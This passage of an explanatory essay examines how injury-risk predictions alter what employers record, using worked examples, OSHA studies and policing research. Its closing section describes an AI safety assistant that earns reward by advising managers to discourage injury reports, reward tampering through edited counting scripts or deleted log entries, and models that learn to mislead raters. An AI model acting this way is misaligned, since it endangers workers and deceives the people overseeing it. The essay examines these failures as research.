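| Unrecorded injuries | 4 | 0.7 |

The model has prevented a third of the injuries at one site and none at the other. More years of forecasts and records would not distinguish the two sites, because both sites have the same forecasts and records every year.

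Medical researchers have studied in some detail how acting on a prediction changes the hazard, since doctors use risk scores to decide whom to treat. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) describes a score that identifies a drug as a risk factor for emergency hospital admission. Doctors take patients off the drug and admissions fall. A new score that links the patients' original prescriptions to these later outcomes will underestimate the drug's danger. Similarly, a company might buy a hoist because a model predicted back strains, then cut the hoist's maintenance budget because the retrained model no longer predicts them.

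When a hoist prevents injuries, the retrained model can underestimate the danger of working without it, but a company can avoid that mistake by remembering why the hoist is there. If the prediction instead reduces reporting, the retrained model predicts an equally low risk even though there may be no hoist protecting workers.

A model's accuracy after deployment is also a poor guide to whether it helps. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a poor prognosis, so they no longer get the treatment, although their tumours respond to it best. Without radiotherapy they die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model's AUC, which measures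 how well it ranks patients, stays high.

If doctors start treating the patients a model ranks as high-risk and the treatment works, those patients do better than predicted and the model's AUC falls. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore argue that a loss of accuracy is sometimes desirable. A safety manager could make the same argument about a model whose highest-ranked sites turn out to have few recorded injuries. The argument would be good if the injury log were complete, but the AUC could equally have fallen because those sites stopped reporting injuries.

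Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for a simple setting, that a model is useless for decisions if its predicted probabilities match outcomes both before and after deployment, because using it has changed nothing. This doesn't hold for true injuries when the labels come from a log. Like the safety adviser in the earlier example, a model might prevent injuries and also increase reporting. If the two effects cancelled out in the log, predictions that matched it before deployment would still match it afterwards, and the model would wrongly seem to have achieved nothing.

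### A more dangerous site with a better score

The model can also rank sites wrongly if people at different sites respond differently to its predictions. Suppose a second site has 20 true injuries per 100 workers and managers who react more harshly to high forecasts, so that s = 0.9 − 0.15p. It records 18 − 3p injuries per 100 workers, and its stable prediction is 4.5, at which only 22.5% of injuries are recorded. The first site's stable prediction is 6, so the second site looks safer even though its true injury rate is twice as high.

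Retraining only on the latest year's log would never reach 4.5. The first model, trained on the log from before deployment, predicts 18 injuries. At any forecast of 6 or more, the formula puts s at zero or below, so we assume that nobody reports anything. The next model therefore predicts zero injuries, reporting returns to 90%, and the site records 18 again. Liley and colleagues prove that this kind of oscillation occurs in their model whenever the response at the stable point is a fall of one or more for each one-unit rise in the prediction. Here, each extra injury in the forecast removes three from the log.

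A site that records 18 injuries one year and none the next would worry any competent safety manager. But developers often train on several years of data to smooth out such swings. If this company averages the injury counts from every year, starting with the year before deployment, its predictions will be 18, 9, 6, then 4.5 every year after that. Other numbers would usually take longer to settle. Averaging makes the forecasts match the log, but it removes the swings, which were the only visible sign that something was wrong.

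### Lower error through fewer reports

A stable model is at least the best fit to the records. An optimal model, which has the lowest error of all once people have responded to it, would be disastrous at the first site.

Write the prediction as a probability t, so that a forecast of 6 per 100 workers becomes t = 0.06. The share of workers with a recorded injury is then q = 0.09 − 0.5t. For a yes-or-no label, the average squared error is

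PR(t) = q(1 − q) + (q − t)²

The term q(1 − q) is the variation in the labels, which remains even if the model predicts the right rate. It is small when almost nobody has a recorded injury, because nearly all the labels are then the same. The term (q − t)² is the penalty for predicting the wrong rate. Substituting for q gives

PR(t) = 2t² − 0.68t + 0.09

which is lowest at t = 0.17.

| Prediction per 100 workers | Recorded injuries | Share of injuries recorded | Performative risk |
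|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 (stable) | 6 | 60% | 0.0564 |
| 10 (the true rate) | 4 | 40% | 0.0420 |
| 17 (optimal) | 0.5 | 5% | 0.0322 |

The optimal model predicts 17 injuries per 100 workers when the true rate is 10 and the site records only 0.5. It has the lowest error because its alarming forecast leaves almost no recorded injuries to predict. A model that predicted the true rate of 10 would also look wrong, since the site would record only 4.

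Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to achieve a low performative risk. *Learning* means fitting current conditions better, and *steering* means moving the data to a distribution that is easier to predict. Replacing the stable model with the optimal one would worsen learning, raising the error on the existing data by 0.0121. Steering would then lower the error by 0.0363, because another 55% of the injuries would disappear from the log.

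Steering can sometimes be desirable. If the same response came from a change in hazards rather than in reporting, a forecast of 17 would cut true injuries from 10 to about 0.6, and a company might gladly accept the inaccurate forecast. The performative risk is identical in both cases, so a developer who minimises it can't tell whether the model is preventing injuries or discouraging workers from reporting them.

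Ordinary retraining would not produce the optimal model, but a company could drift towards it by trying several versions at similar sites and keeping the one with the lowest error afterwards. Some methods surveyed by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner do this systematically, by making small changes to a deployed model and measuring the resulting error. AI systems trained to act on an outcome could learn the same shortcut.

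Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when people respond weakly to predictions and the loss is well behaved. But for this site, their bound allows a gap of up to 50 injuries per 100 workers. The actual gap is 11, which is more than the number of people hurt.

A model that predicts 17 injuries where the site records 0.5 would be easy to catch by comparing its forecast with the log. The stable model passes that test, but passing means little. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that developers can always find predictions that match the outcomes those predictions influence, however people respond. Someone who looked only at the resulting data might believe that the model had no influence.

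Perdomo constructs a case in which such predictions are the worst possible. The chance of the outcome is one percentage point above the prediction if the prediction is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A model that switches at random between 50% and very slightly more matches the outcome rates almost perfectly, but its squared error is about 0.25, no better than tossing a coin. A model that always predicted 0% would have an error of 0.01.

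### When a high score brings more recording

A high score can also increase reporting. The company might send an auditor to sites with high scores, and the auditor might find injuries nobody had logged. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call a feedback loop self-fulfilling when acting on predictions tends to confirm them, and self-negating when it tends to prevent the predicted outcome. The loop was self-negating at the sites described so far, where a high score led to fewer records. It is self-fulfilling when a high score prompts an audit that adds injuries to the record.

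Suppose two sites each have 10 true injuries per 100 workers. The company audits any site with a score above 5, and an audit raises the share of injuries recorded from 40% to 90%. The sites start with scores of 6 and 4, perhaps because one had an unlucky year. The first site is audited, records 9 injuries per 100 workers and gets a score of 9 the next year, so the company audits it again. The second site records 4 and keeps its score of 4. Both scores are now stable and match the injury log, but the first is more than twice the second even though the sites are equally dangerous.

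The audited site's log is much more complete, which is a benefit. The harm comes from comparing it with the log of an unaudited site. A single bad year can determine which site gets attention from then on.

This example depends on the cut-off at 5. If s rose gradually with the score and the response was weak enough, both sites would converge to the same score wherever they started. Perdomo notes that cut-offs violate the usual limit on sensitivity, because a tiny change in the score can cause a large change in treatment. Cut-offs are still common. Perdomo's example is school counsellors who give extra attention to students with a predicted probability below a fixed threshold.

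The best-known example of this loop is in policing. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models one officer who visits one of two areas each day. The chance of visiting an area equals its share of the crimes recorded so far, and the officer records only crimes seen during these visits. If a visit has a 10% chance of uncovering a crime in one area and an 11% chance in the other, the officer eventually spends almost all their time in the second area. If the two chances are equal, the long-run split of visits is random and depends on how many crimes each area had on record at the start.

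Residents' own crime reports weaken the loop, because they arrive no matter where the officer goes. The area with the 10% rate has about 47.6% of the crime. Under Ensign and colleagues' formula, it gets 46.4% of the visits if residents' reports have half the weight in the data, with the officer's discoveries making up the rest, but only 29% if residents' reports have a twentieth. Workers report many injuries without an auditor, so a runaway loop is less likely in workplaces than in this model of policing. It becomes more likely as workers report less and the company relies more on what its auditors find.

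### Testing whether predictions affect the records

Experiments can test whether a particular model changes the records. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, define a narrower kind of performative prediction that makes such tests easier. Under *outcome performativity*, a prediction can change the label but not the features. The chance of a positive label is a fixed function p\*(x, ŷ) of the features x and the prediction ŷ. In their example, a school system predicts which students will graduate. The prediction may affect how much help a student gets, and so whether the student graduates, but it can't change the student's earlier test scores.

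Over a single year, an injury model fits this definition well, since this year's forecast can't alter last year's log. It fits less well over several years, because past injuries are often a model's most useful feature, and an injury that goes unreported this year lowers the site's score next year. The definition also excludes influence between sites, but if managers compete for the best place in a ranking, the records at one site may depend on another site's forecast.

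Kim and Perdomo prove that if developers first assign predictions at random and observe what follows, they can train one model that supports good decisions for many goals, including accurate forecasts and better outcomes. Someone still has to choose the goal. At the first example site, a company that chose to minimise recorded injuries would get a forecast of 18 or more, at which nobody reports anything. The forecast that minimised squared error was 17, so even a developer who wanted only accuracy would choose nearly the same forecast.

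*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) uses random assignment to test for outcome performativity, in which a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. A coin toss assigns each case a prediction of 0 or 1, and a standard statistical test then compares the outcomes of the two groups. The assignment must be random because sites with high forecasts normally differ from those with low ones, so a simple comparison of their records would mix the influence of the forecast with the reasons for it.

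The test needs a lot of data when the effect is small. If a and b are the chances of a positive outcome in the two groups, the number of cases needed in each is roughly

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] ÷ [2(a − b)²]

Suppose 6% of workers have a recorded injury when their manager gets a low forecast and 4% when the manager gets a high one. The formula gives about 910 workers per group. If the rates are 5% and 4.5%, it gives about 13,900. These numbers are optimistic because a typical result at these sizes only just reaches statistical significance, so about half of such experiments would miss the effect. An experiment that randomised managers would need more people, because workers under one manager share the same forecast.

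Gower-Winter and Krempl call the cases that a given budget can't resolve *regions of indistinguishability*. They applied their test to data from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items at random, treating each item's position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. In the menswear data they found a very small effect, which the test detected only 52% of the time in samples of 100,000. A safety department with 3,000 employees could easily run the test, find nothing, and wrongly conclude that its model had no influence.

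The test also depends on reliable injury records. If high forecasts led to fewer recorded injuries, the company would know that the forecasts had changed something, but not whether fewer people had been hurt. To find out, it would have to ask workers in both groups about their injuries. Random forecasts also raise an ethical problem, because a dangerous site might get a low one and lose help it needs.

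A trial at a few sites may also mislead a company about the rest. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a model generalises when people in both the training sample and the wider population react to it. In the worst case, their reactions make the predictions come true in the sample and false in the population. One can imagine this at a company that tries out a model at five sites. Its auditors have time to visit every site with a high score, and they find unlogged injuries, so the predictions seem right. When the company extends the model to 200 sites, it has too few auditors. Most managers get a high score and no visit, and the easiest way to improve the score is to discourage reports.

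Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how wrong a model can be when people react to its predictions. The limits loosen as more people react, so there is a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it. In their example of a navigation app, the company can count the drivers who changed their route because of a prediction, but an employer can't count the workers who didn't report an injury because of one.

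### Scores that the workforce never sees

One objection is that many risk models are never shown to the people who report injuries. An analyst at head office may be the only person who sees the scores, and a warehouse worker with a strain can hardly change what they report in response to a score they never see.

The objection is sound if the score affects nothing that workers or managers notice. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions, which can change events, from private ones, which can't. The models that Johnson and colleagues built to find better targets for OSHA inspections were private in this sense because they were part of a study of past data. They had the usual problems with unreported injuries but didn't make those problems worse.

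Most employers buy a risk model to act on it. A manager who has never seen the score may still notice an extra audit, a higher insurance charge or a smaller bonus. If recorded injuries raise the score that leads to these consequences, the manager has a reason to keep injuries out of the log, even if nobody explains how the model works. The score's effect on reporting depends on whether people can see its consequences and whether those consequences give them a reason to report more or less.

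Some uses of the scores give workers no reason to withhold reports. If engineers use the scores to decide where to install machine guards, the guards may not make workers any less willing to report a cut hand. The model would still affect hazards, so the problem Liley and colleagues describe would remain, but the injury log would be no less complete. Hiding the scores from managers and using them only to direct repairs therefore seems a sensible precaution, though it would be hard to maintain in a company that also pays managers by their injury rates.

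People may also respond to the existence of a model rather than to its predictions. Suppose workers hear that an algorithm now analyses every injury report, and s falls from 0.9 to 0.6 at every site, whatever the scores are. The sensitivity ε is then zero, because every model produces the same data. Retraining settles immediately, and an experiment with random forecasts finds no difference between the groups, even though a third of the reports have disappeared. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework of Perdomo and colleagues doesn't cover the case in which no model is in use, so it can't define the effect of deploying one. To measure that effect, a company would have to compare sites that have the model with similar sites that don't, and start before news of the algorithm had reached both.

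## Evidence that acting on injury records changes the records

None of the injury models described so far comes with a comparison of injury reporting before and after an employer began using it. The closest evidence comes from regulators, who have long used a much simpler score, the employer's recorded injury rate, to decide where to send inspectors. This gives employers an incentive to leave injuries out of their records, as a model would if high scores brought unwelcome attention.

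### Inspectors who read the log first

In late 1981, US inspectors began reading a plant's injury log before deciding whether to inspect the plant. GAO's *Assuring Accuracy in Employer Injury and Illness Records* (1988) describes the procedure. OSHA sent inspectors to manufacturing plants in high-hazard industries, where they first used the log to calculate the plant's rate of lost-workday injuries (those that led to days off or restricted duties) per 100 full-time workers. If the rate was below the average for all manufacturing, the inspector left without seeing the shop floor. In fiscal year 1984, about half of OSHA's targeted safety inspections ended this way.

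A single entry in the log could decide whether a plant got a full inspection. When the average was 4.2, a plant with 100 full-time workers got one if it had recorded five injuries but not if it had recorded four.

*The Effect of OSHA Records-Check Inspections on Reported Occupational Injuries* (Ruser and Smith, 1988) tested whether plants responded to the rule by reporting fewer injuries. It used Bureau of Labor Statistics survey data from 1979 to 1985, which covered the years before and after the rule began. Some states that ran their own safety programmes had not adopted the rule, and it did not apply to low-hazard manufacturers. Ruser and Smith could therefore compare high-hazard plants under the rule with similar plants in states without it and with low-hazard plants.

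In an invented example, the reported rate falls from 10 to 8.5 at plants under the rule and from 10 to 9.3 at similar plants elsewhere. Something other than the rule, such as the 1981–82 recession, presumably caused the fall to 9.3. The rate at plants under the rule ends up about 9% lower than at the other plants, and this difference is the estimated effect of the rule.

The real data covered 3,059 plants that OSHA had not inspected. This makes the result easier to interpret, because an inspection can change both the hazards and the log, but at these plants only the prospect of an inspection could have had an effect. Using four statistical models, Ruser and Smith found that reported rates fell by 5% to 14% at plants potentially subject to the rule, other things being equal. GAO describes the same research as showing underreporting of up to 7% in high-hazard industries and does not explain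 the lower figure. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, and so is its cause.

Ruser and Smith acknowledged that the plants might really have become safer. A manager could stay below the average by preventing injuries, and the rule may have drawn attention to safety. The comparison states had chosen to reject the rule. Of 22 state and territorial programmes GAO surveyed, 13 had never adopted it. Officials from five of these thought it wasted resources, and officials from four thought it encouraged underreporting. A new state safety campaign in the early 1980s could distort a comparison of changes over time, though a lasting difference between the two groups of states would not.

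Ruser and Smith (1991), in *Reestimating Osha's Effects*, again found some underreporting at uninspected plants covered by the rule, but none at inspected plants. They also found no evidence that inspections, or the threat of them, reduced injury rates. This makes prevention a less likely explanation for the earlier result but doesn't rule it out, because the records check directly rewarded a low injury rate, while the ordinary threat of an inspection gives a plant little reason to aim for a particular rate. Both papers are by Ruser and Smith and rely on what employers chose to report.

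OSHA's enforcement files contain more direct signs of evasion. Between January 1986 and September 1987, OSHA cited 65 employers for serious record-keeping violations. Nine of them had earlier avoided a full inspection because their logs showed low injury rates. One of the nine, a meat-packer that OSHA fined $690,000, had avoided a full inspection twice.

Deliberate evasion probably explains only part of the missing data. In 1987 inspectors visited about 200 manufacturing sites in Massachusetts and Missouri and rebuilt their injury logs from medical records, compensation reports and interviews with workers. According to GAO, employers had left out about 25% of lost-workday injuries. At 9% of the sites, the omissions were wilful, or large enough to lower the site's injury rate significantly or bring it below the national average. Confusion about the rules was also common, since 36% of employers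 had recorded injuries they didn't need to. These sites don't represent the whole country, but an effect of 5% to 14% would be smaller than the total gap inspectors found there.

### What the records check missed

In January 1986, OSHA began inspecting every tenth site on its list in full, regardless of what the site's injury log showed. This let it check the rule with evidence that employers could not edit. GAO reviewed all 148 such inspections from eight OSHA offices. Twenty-six of the sites had no log, and the rest divided as follows.

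| Recorded injury rate | Sites | At least one serious violation | Five or more | Average number |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At or above the national average | 72 | 76% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Below the national average | 50 | 60% | 16% | 2.1 |

The recorded injury rate partly indicated danger, but under the old rule inspectors would have left 30 sites that had serious violations. Nobody can say how many of those sites had unrecorded injuries, because a plant can run an unguarded machine for years before it hurts someone.

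OSHA gradually relied less on the logs. From March 1988, its inspectors had to walk through the hazardous areas of every site they visited. The Cato Institute (1991) reported that OSHA had recently discontinued the records check, partly out of concern that firms were underreporting injuries to avoid inspections.

### A cutoff that came after the reports

OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme, which Johnson and colleagues later proposed to improve with machine learning, began in 1999. It gave employers less opportunity to aim for a rate that would keep them off the inspection list, because they reported their rates before OSHA set the cutoff. For example, employers sent in their 2002 figures during 2003, and OSHA used them to choose sites for inspection between April 2004 and August 2005. Most sites went on the primary list if they had more than 15 cases involving days away from work, restricted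 duties or a job transfer per 100 full-time workers (the DART rate).

Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, used the cutoff to estimate what an inspection does. A site with a rate of 15.1 is probably much like one with a rate of 14.9, but OSHA was far more likely to inspect it. If recorded injuries later differ between sites just above and just below the line, the extra inspections are the likely cause. This is a *regression discontinuity* design, and it is "fuzzy" when crossing the line changes the chance of an inspection without making one certain:

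effect of an inspection = jump in the later injury rate at the cutoff ÷ jump in the chance of an inspection at the cutoff

Li and Singleton used 154,808 pairs of reports from 61,702 workplaces, with the reports in each pair four years apart. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of an inspection by about 23 percentage points. An inspection lowered the DART rate in the year after the inspection cycle by an estimated 1.8 cases per 100 workers, or about 20%. The estimates for later years showed no benefit, but they were imprecise.

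They also ran the analysis on 1996 reports, which OSHA never used for targeting, and on reports from states outside the programme. The cutoff should have made no difference in either set, and neither showed a significant jump in inspections or injury rates. So the fall probably comes from the programme, but recorded injuries would also fall if recently inspected employers hid more cases to avoid another inspection.

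Li and Singleton give four reasons to doubt this explanation. The first is the timing of the cutoff, which meant that an employer could not know exactly where it would fall. But OSHA left the cutoff unchanged in some years, and an employer doesn't need to know it to see that a lower rate is more likely to fall below it. When Li and Singleton restricted the data in three ways to employers less able to anticipate the cutoff, the estimated fall was between 1.1 and 2.0 cases per 100 workers, which was similar to the main estimate but not statistically significant.

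Their next reason is that reported rates were distributed smoothly around the cutoff. If employers had trimmed their figures to escape the list, one would expect too many sites slightly below the cutoff and too few slightly above it. The smooth distribution is good evidence against trimming to just under the cutoff, but an employer who had 18 cases per 100 workers and reported 11 would not add to the number of sites just below 15. The evidence also comes from the reports that OSHA used to choose sites, whereas the worry is mainly about reports that employers filed after an inspection.

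Another reason is that OSHA inspections include an audit of past records, which may deter employers from hiding cases. The last reason is that when OSHA inspected sites again within a year of the inspection cycle, it cited only 0.32% of those above the cutoff and 0.35% of those below for record-keeping violations.

Such low numbers aren't reassuring, because inspectors often fail to notice missing injuries. GAO reports that OSHA found record-keeping violations in 8% of its inspections in fiscal year 1987, mostly for having no log. The inspectors who rebuilt logs in Massachusetts and Missouri found violations at 75% of employers, though some were minor. They spent an average of 40 hours on each inspection, compared with 10 for a typical targeted one. A later GAO report found that OSHA's record audits took place about two years after the injuries and that inspectors heard little from workers.

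The types of injury also leave room for doubt. The DART rate fell by an estimated 1.8 cases per 100 workers, but the rate of all recordable cases fell by only 0.8. If these estimates are right, cases needing only medical treatment rose by about one. Li and Singleton suggest that inspections made injuries less severe. Employers might instead have become less willing to log cases as restricted duty, which would lower the rate that OSHA used for targeting. The estimates are too imprecise to support either explanation with much confidence.

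The discontinuity design also cannot detect a change in reporting that affects all employers equally. If Site-Specific Targeting had made every employer report 10% fewer injuries, sites on both sides of the line would have changed together and the comparison would have shown no effect. Ruser and Smith, who studied the records check, looked for this kind of general response in plants that OSHA had not inspected. The two findings are compatible because a targeting rule could reduce reporting across an industry while the inspections it triggers prevent injuries.

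### A letter about a high score

OSHA also wrote to employers whose DART rate was above a much lower threshold, 7 per 100 workers in the 2002 data, to tell them that their rate was high compared with the national average. This letter was roughly the old programme's closest equivalent to sending a manager a risk score. It carried little threat of inspection, since crossing the threshold raised the chance of one by only about 1.5 percentage points.

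If employers had responded by preventing or hiding many injuries, reported rates should later have been lower just above the line than just below it. Li and Singleton found rates about 0.2 cases per 100 workers higher just above the line, a difference that could easily be chance. Within the usual margin of error, rates could have fallen by at most about 0.04. A score with no serious consequences may therefore have little lasting effect on the log. But these figures come from the year after the inspection cycle, so a brief reaction to the letter could have faded by then. Better reporting could also have masked some prevention.

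OSHA once ran a programme to check the accuracy of records at workplaces with low injury rates. Its first instructions covered sites in selected industries with DART rates of 4.2 or less, and the revised instructions moved the search to sites with rates between 4.2 and 8.0. The new range was a sensible place to look for employers who under-recorded injuries to stay below an inspection cutoff, because the cutoffs for manufacturers in the 2008 data were 5 for the secondary inspection list and 7 for the primary one.

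### When an inspection might make the log fuller

An inspection can also increase recorded injuries, because the inspector may explain which cases belong in the log or fine an employer who left some out. The log will then understate the benefit of inspections, as it did with the safety adviser in the earlier example. This mechanism is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it.

In *The Impact of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries*, Mendeloff and Gray (2003) found a pattern that might reflect better record-keeping after inspections. They matched inspections to yearly changes in reported injuries at 16,036 manufacturing workplaces from 1992 to 1998. Reported injuries fell after inspections that led to a penalty and rose, by about half as much on average, after inspections that did not. Mendeloff and Gray suggest that avoiding a penalty made managers complacent. More complete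 injury logs would produce the same increase. However, an employer with a badly incomplete log would probably have been penalized, so one would expect record-keeping to improve most after inspections that led to a penalty.

They also found that inspections with penalties seemed to prevent fewer injuries over time. In one of their models, the reduction in lost-workday injuries was 15% in 1979–85, 8% in 1987–91 and 1% in 1992–98. None of the explanations they examined was satisfactory. Better recording after inspections might account for some of the first drop in the effect, because OSHA became much stricter about logs in 1986, but it is a poor explanation for the second drop, which was just as large.

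At unionised workplaces, inspections with penalties often preceded a rise in injuries that led only to restricted duties, and this rise more than offset any fall in injuries with days away from work. Mendeloff and Gray attribute the rise to changes in how managers ran the workplace. A company that starts to offer light duties to people with strained backs would produce this pattern without preventing any strains. In a risk model trained only on injuries with days away, like the one Johnson and colleagues built, the change would appear as prevention.

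Workers' compensation claims avoid some of these difficulties, because an employer can't cancel a claim by leaving the injury off the log. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) used them to study inspections in California, where the safety regulator had to choose some workplaces at random. ISHN describes the study as the first evaluation of this "clinical trial". According to Li and Singleton, inspections were randomly assigned among 409 workplaces in high-risk industries between 1996 and 2006, and the study found that they reduced injuries by 9.4%. The Department of Labor (2014) adds that the cost of injuries fell by 26% and that compensation records may capture injuries better than employers' own reports. It rates the causal evidence as only moderate, because it does not regard the study as a true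 randomised trial.

The California result, which comes from claims, is close to the 9% reduction in serious injuries that Johnson and colleagues found nationally in employers' own reports. If employers mostly responded to inspections by keeping cases off the log, the reduction in their reports should be noticeably larger than the reduction in claims. The similar results are encouraging evidence that inspections prevent injuries, but not proof, because the two studies cover different workplaces and kinds of injury, and anxious employers may also discourage claims.

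### A comparison with predictive policing

Police forces that use past crime records to decide where to patrol face related problems, such as the runaway loop that Ensign and colleagues modelled. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The Effect of Differential Victim Crime Reporting on Predictive Policing Systems*, examined a different source of error, crimes that victims don't report. They simulated a system that predicts crime hotspots, using survey data from Bogotá on how often people in each district are victims of crime and how often they report it. When reporting rates differed between districts, predicted hotspots moved away from some districts with a lot of crime and little reporting, towards districts where people reported more.

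The simulation of victims' reports is the closer parallel to workplace injuries, because most injuries enter the log only if the injured person reports them. A model trained on such reports can go wrong without a feedback loop, since unequal reporting alone can make it rank a dangerous site as lower risk than a safer one. The feedback loop applies mainly to companies whose auditors search for unlogged injuries.

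The incentives in policing and workplace safety are less alike. A resident who reports a burglary usually has no reason to make the neighbourhood look safe, whereas an employer writes the injury log that determines its own score. More police attention tends to add crime records, while the prospect of more attention from a safety regulator may lead employers to record fewer injuries. Both policing studies also rely on models and simulations, so they show how such errors can arise but can't be used to estimate how much a workplace model would change reporting.

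### What a decisive study would compare

A convincing test would randomly assign a company's sites to three groups. The first would have no risk model. In the second, engineers would use the model's scores only to choose repairs. In the third, the scores would also affect audits and managers' bonuses. If injury reporting fell only in the third group, the consequences of a high score would be the cause. If it fell in both groups with a model, having a model might be enough to reduce reporting.

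Researchers would need to start measuring before anyone at the sites heard about the model. They would also need to include sites that never received an audit, because the underreporting Ruser and Smith found was at uninspected plants. A comparison limited to sites near a cutoff would miss a fall in reporting at every site.

An anonymous survey at every site would ask workers whether they had been hurt and whether they had told anyone. With workers' consent, researchers could match the answers to the log and estimate s, the share of true injuries that the employer recorded, separately from the number of people hurt. Rebuilding logs from company files, as inspectors did in 1987, would also help, but those files contain few of the injuries that workers kept to themselves.

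The study would have to be large. Suppose the model lowers s from 60% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, researchers would need answers from about 385 injured workers in each group. If one worker in ten is hurt each year, they would have to survey about 3,850 workers per group. In practice they would need considerably more, because people at the same site share a manager and may all stop reporting injuries together.

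## Reward models trained on outcomes the system influences

Developers normally train a workplace risk model to match the injury log, not to lower the number of injuries recorded in it. They train other AI systems to bring about a result, such as a satisfied user or a working program. If such a system can influence how people measure the result, training may favour outputs that improve the measurement without improving the result. Most research on this problem concerns chatbots and coding systems that learn from people's ratings.

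### From ratings to rewards

Developers ask people to judge answers to medical questions because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, people rate a sample of the system's outputs or say which of two is better. Developers use these judgements to train a *reward model*, which predicts how people would judge a new output. They then adjust the AI system to make outputs with high predicted scores more likely. This last stage needs far more judgements than people could supply, so developers use the reward model's predictions instead.

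When raters compare two outputs, A and B, developers usually assume that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

Here R is the value of an output to the rater, and β measures how consistently the rater picks the more valuable of two outputs. If β is 1 and A is worth one unit more than B, the rater picks A about 73% of the time. Training the reward model means estimating R from many such choices.

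A reward model can also learn from logged outcomes, such as how many injuries a site recorded after its managers followed a piece of advice.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish an output's true quality, the rating a person with limited time gives it, and the score the AI system receives in training. Raters miss subtle errors and favor confident answers, and a reward model that imitates them inherits these weaknesses. True quality, rating and score each have a counterpart in injury records.

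| Workplace injuries | AI system trained on ratings |
|---|---|
| True injuries | True quality of the outputs |
| Workers' reports | Raters' judgements |
| Model trained on the injury log | Reward model trained on the judgements |
| Manager with a bonus for a low count | AI system trained to get a high score |

A manager is a better match for the AI system than a worker with a bonus. The manager gains from a low injury count and has influence over the people who report injuries, much as the system is rewarded for high ratings and can influence its raters. A worker with a bonus both supplies the report and gains by withholding it, whereas raters gain nothing when a system scores well.

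### A safety assistant that lowers the count

Suppose a site has 10 injuries a year and records 8 of them. The company trains an AI assistant to advise its managers, and the assistant loses one point of reward for every recorded injury. It can suggest ways to fix a hazard or changes that discourage workers from reporting injuries.

| Advice | True injuries | Reporting probability s | Recorded injuries | Reward |
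|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 10 | 0.8 | 8 | −8 |
| Fix the hazard | 7 | 0.8 | 5.6 | −5.6 |
| Discourage reports | 10 | 0.4 | 4 | −4 |

Discouraging reports earns the higher reward although it prevents no injuries. To earn the same reward by fixing hazards, the assistant would have to halve the number of actual injuries. The harmful advice could also look innocuous, such as a suggestion to lengthen the incident form or put up a poster explaining that most back pain comes with age.

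Developers usually limit how far training can move a system from its earlier behaviour. Under a common form of this limit, training multiplies the odds of one kind of advice over another by e^(kd), where d is the difference in reward and k is the weight given to the reward. Suppose the assistant initially advises fixing hazards in 95% of cases and discourages reports in 5%.

| Strength of training, k | Advice that discourages reports | Recorded injuries | True injuries |
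|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 5% | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 21% | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 56% | 4.7 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 97% | 4.0 | 9.9 |

With stronger training, the log shows fewer injuries while the site becomes more dangerous. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a similar rule for *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. To a first approximation, training increases sycophancy if agreeable answers already score higher on average than the others. In the safety example, discouraging reports scores 1.6 points higher on average.

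Waiting a year to see the result of each piece of advice would be impractical, so a company would more likely train a reward model on its past records and use it to score the assistant's suggestions. If bonuses suppress reports, sites that introduced them will have recorded fewer injuries, and the reward model will give a high score to advice to introduce bonuses.

The reward model may also become less accurate as the assistant changes, because it was trained on the assistant's earlier behaviour. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds better results in summarisation and chat from reweighting the old data and retraining the reward model as the system changes. That would help with advice that was rare in the old data, but it couldn't fill in injuries missing from that data.

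### Gaming, tampering and persuasion

The assistant could exploit a flaw in the measure without interfering with how injuries are recorded. For example, it might recommend that the site clinic try ice and over-the-counter ibuprofen before anything stronger, which lawfully keeps many strains off a US injury log. The log would be accurate under the recordkeeping rules, and the company could fix the problem by choosing a better measure.

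Tampering is different because it would corrupt a better measure too. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines *reward tampering* as improper influence on the process that produces the reward, which excludes gaming a badly chosen reward. The paper separates interference with the function that calculates the reward from interference with the information that function receives. An assistant with access to the company's database could do either, by editing the script that counts injuries or by deleting entries from the log.

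The assistant could also change what people report without altering the database. Everitt and colleagues' definition would count this as interference with the reward's inputs, but it is harder to police than a deleted entry because good advice also changes what people report. For example, an assistant that tells a worker a bruise needs no report may be correct. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines AI systems that can alter the standards by which people judge them. It compares eight definitions of alignment, meaning agreement between a system's behaviour and what people want, and finds that each may either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to use.

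### Raters who approve wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a system more convincing without making it correct more often. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. The researchers knew the correct results, so they could count how often people approved a wrong answer or a faulty program.

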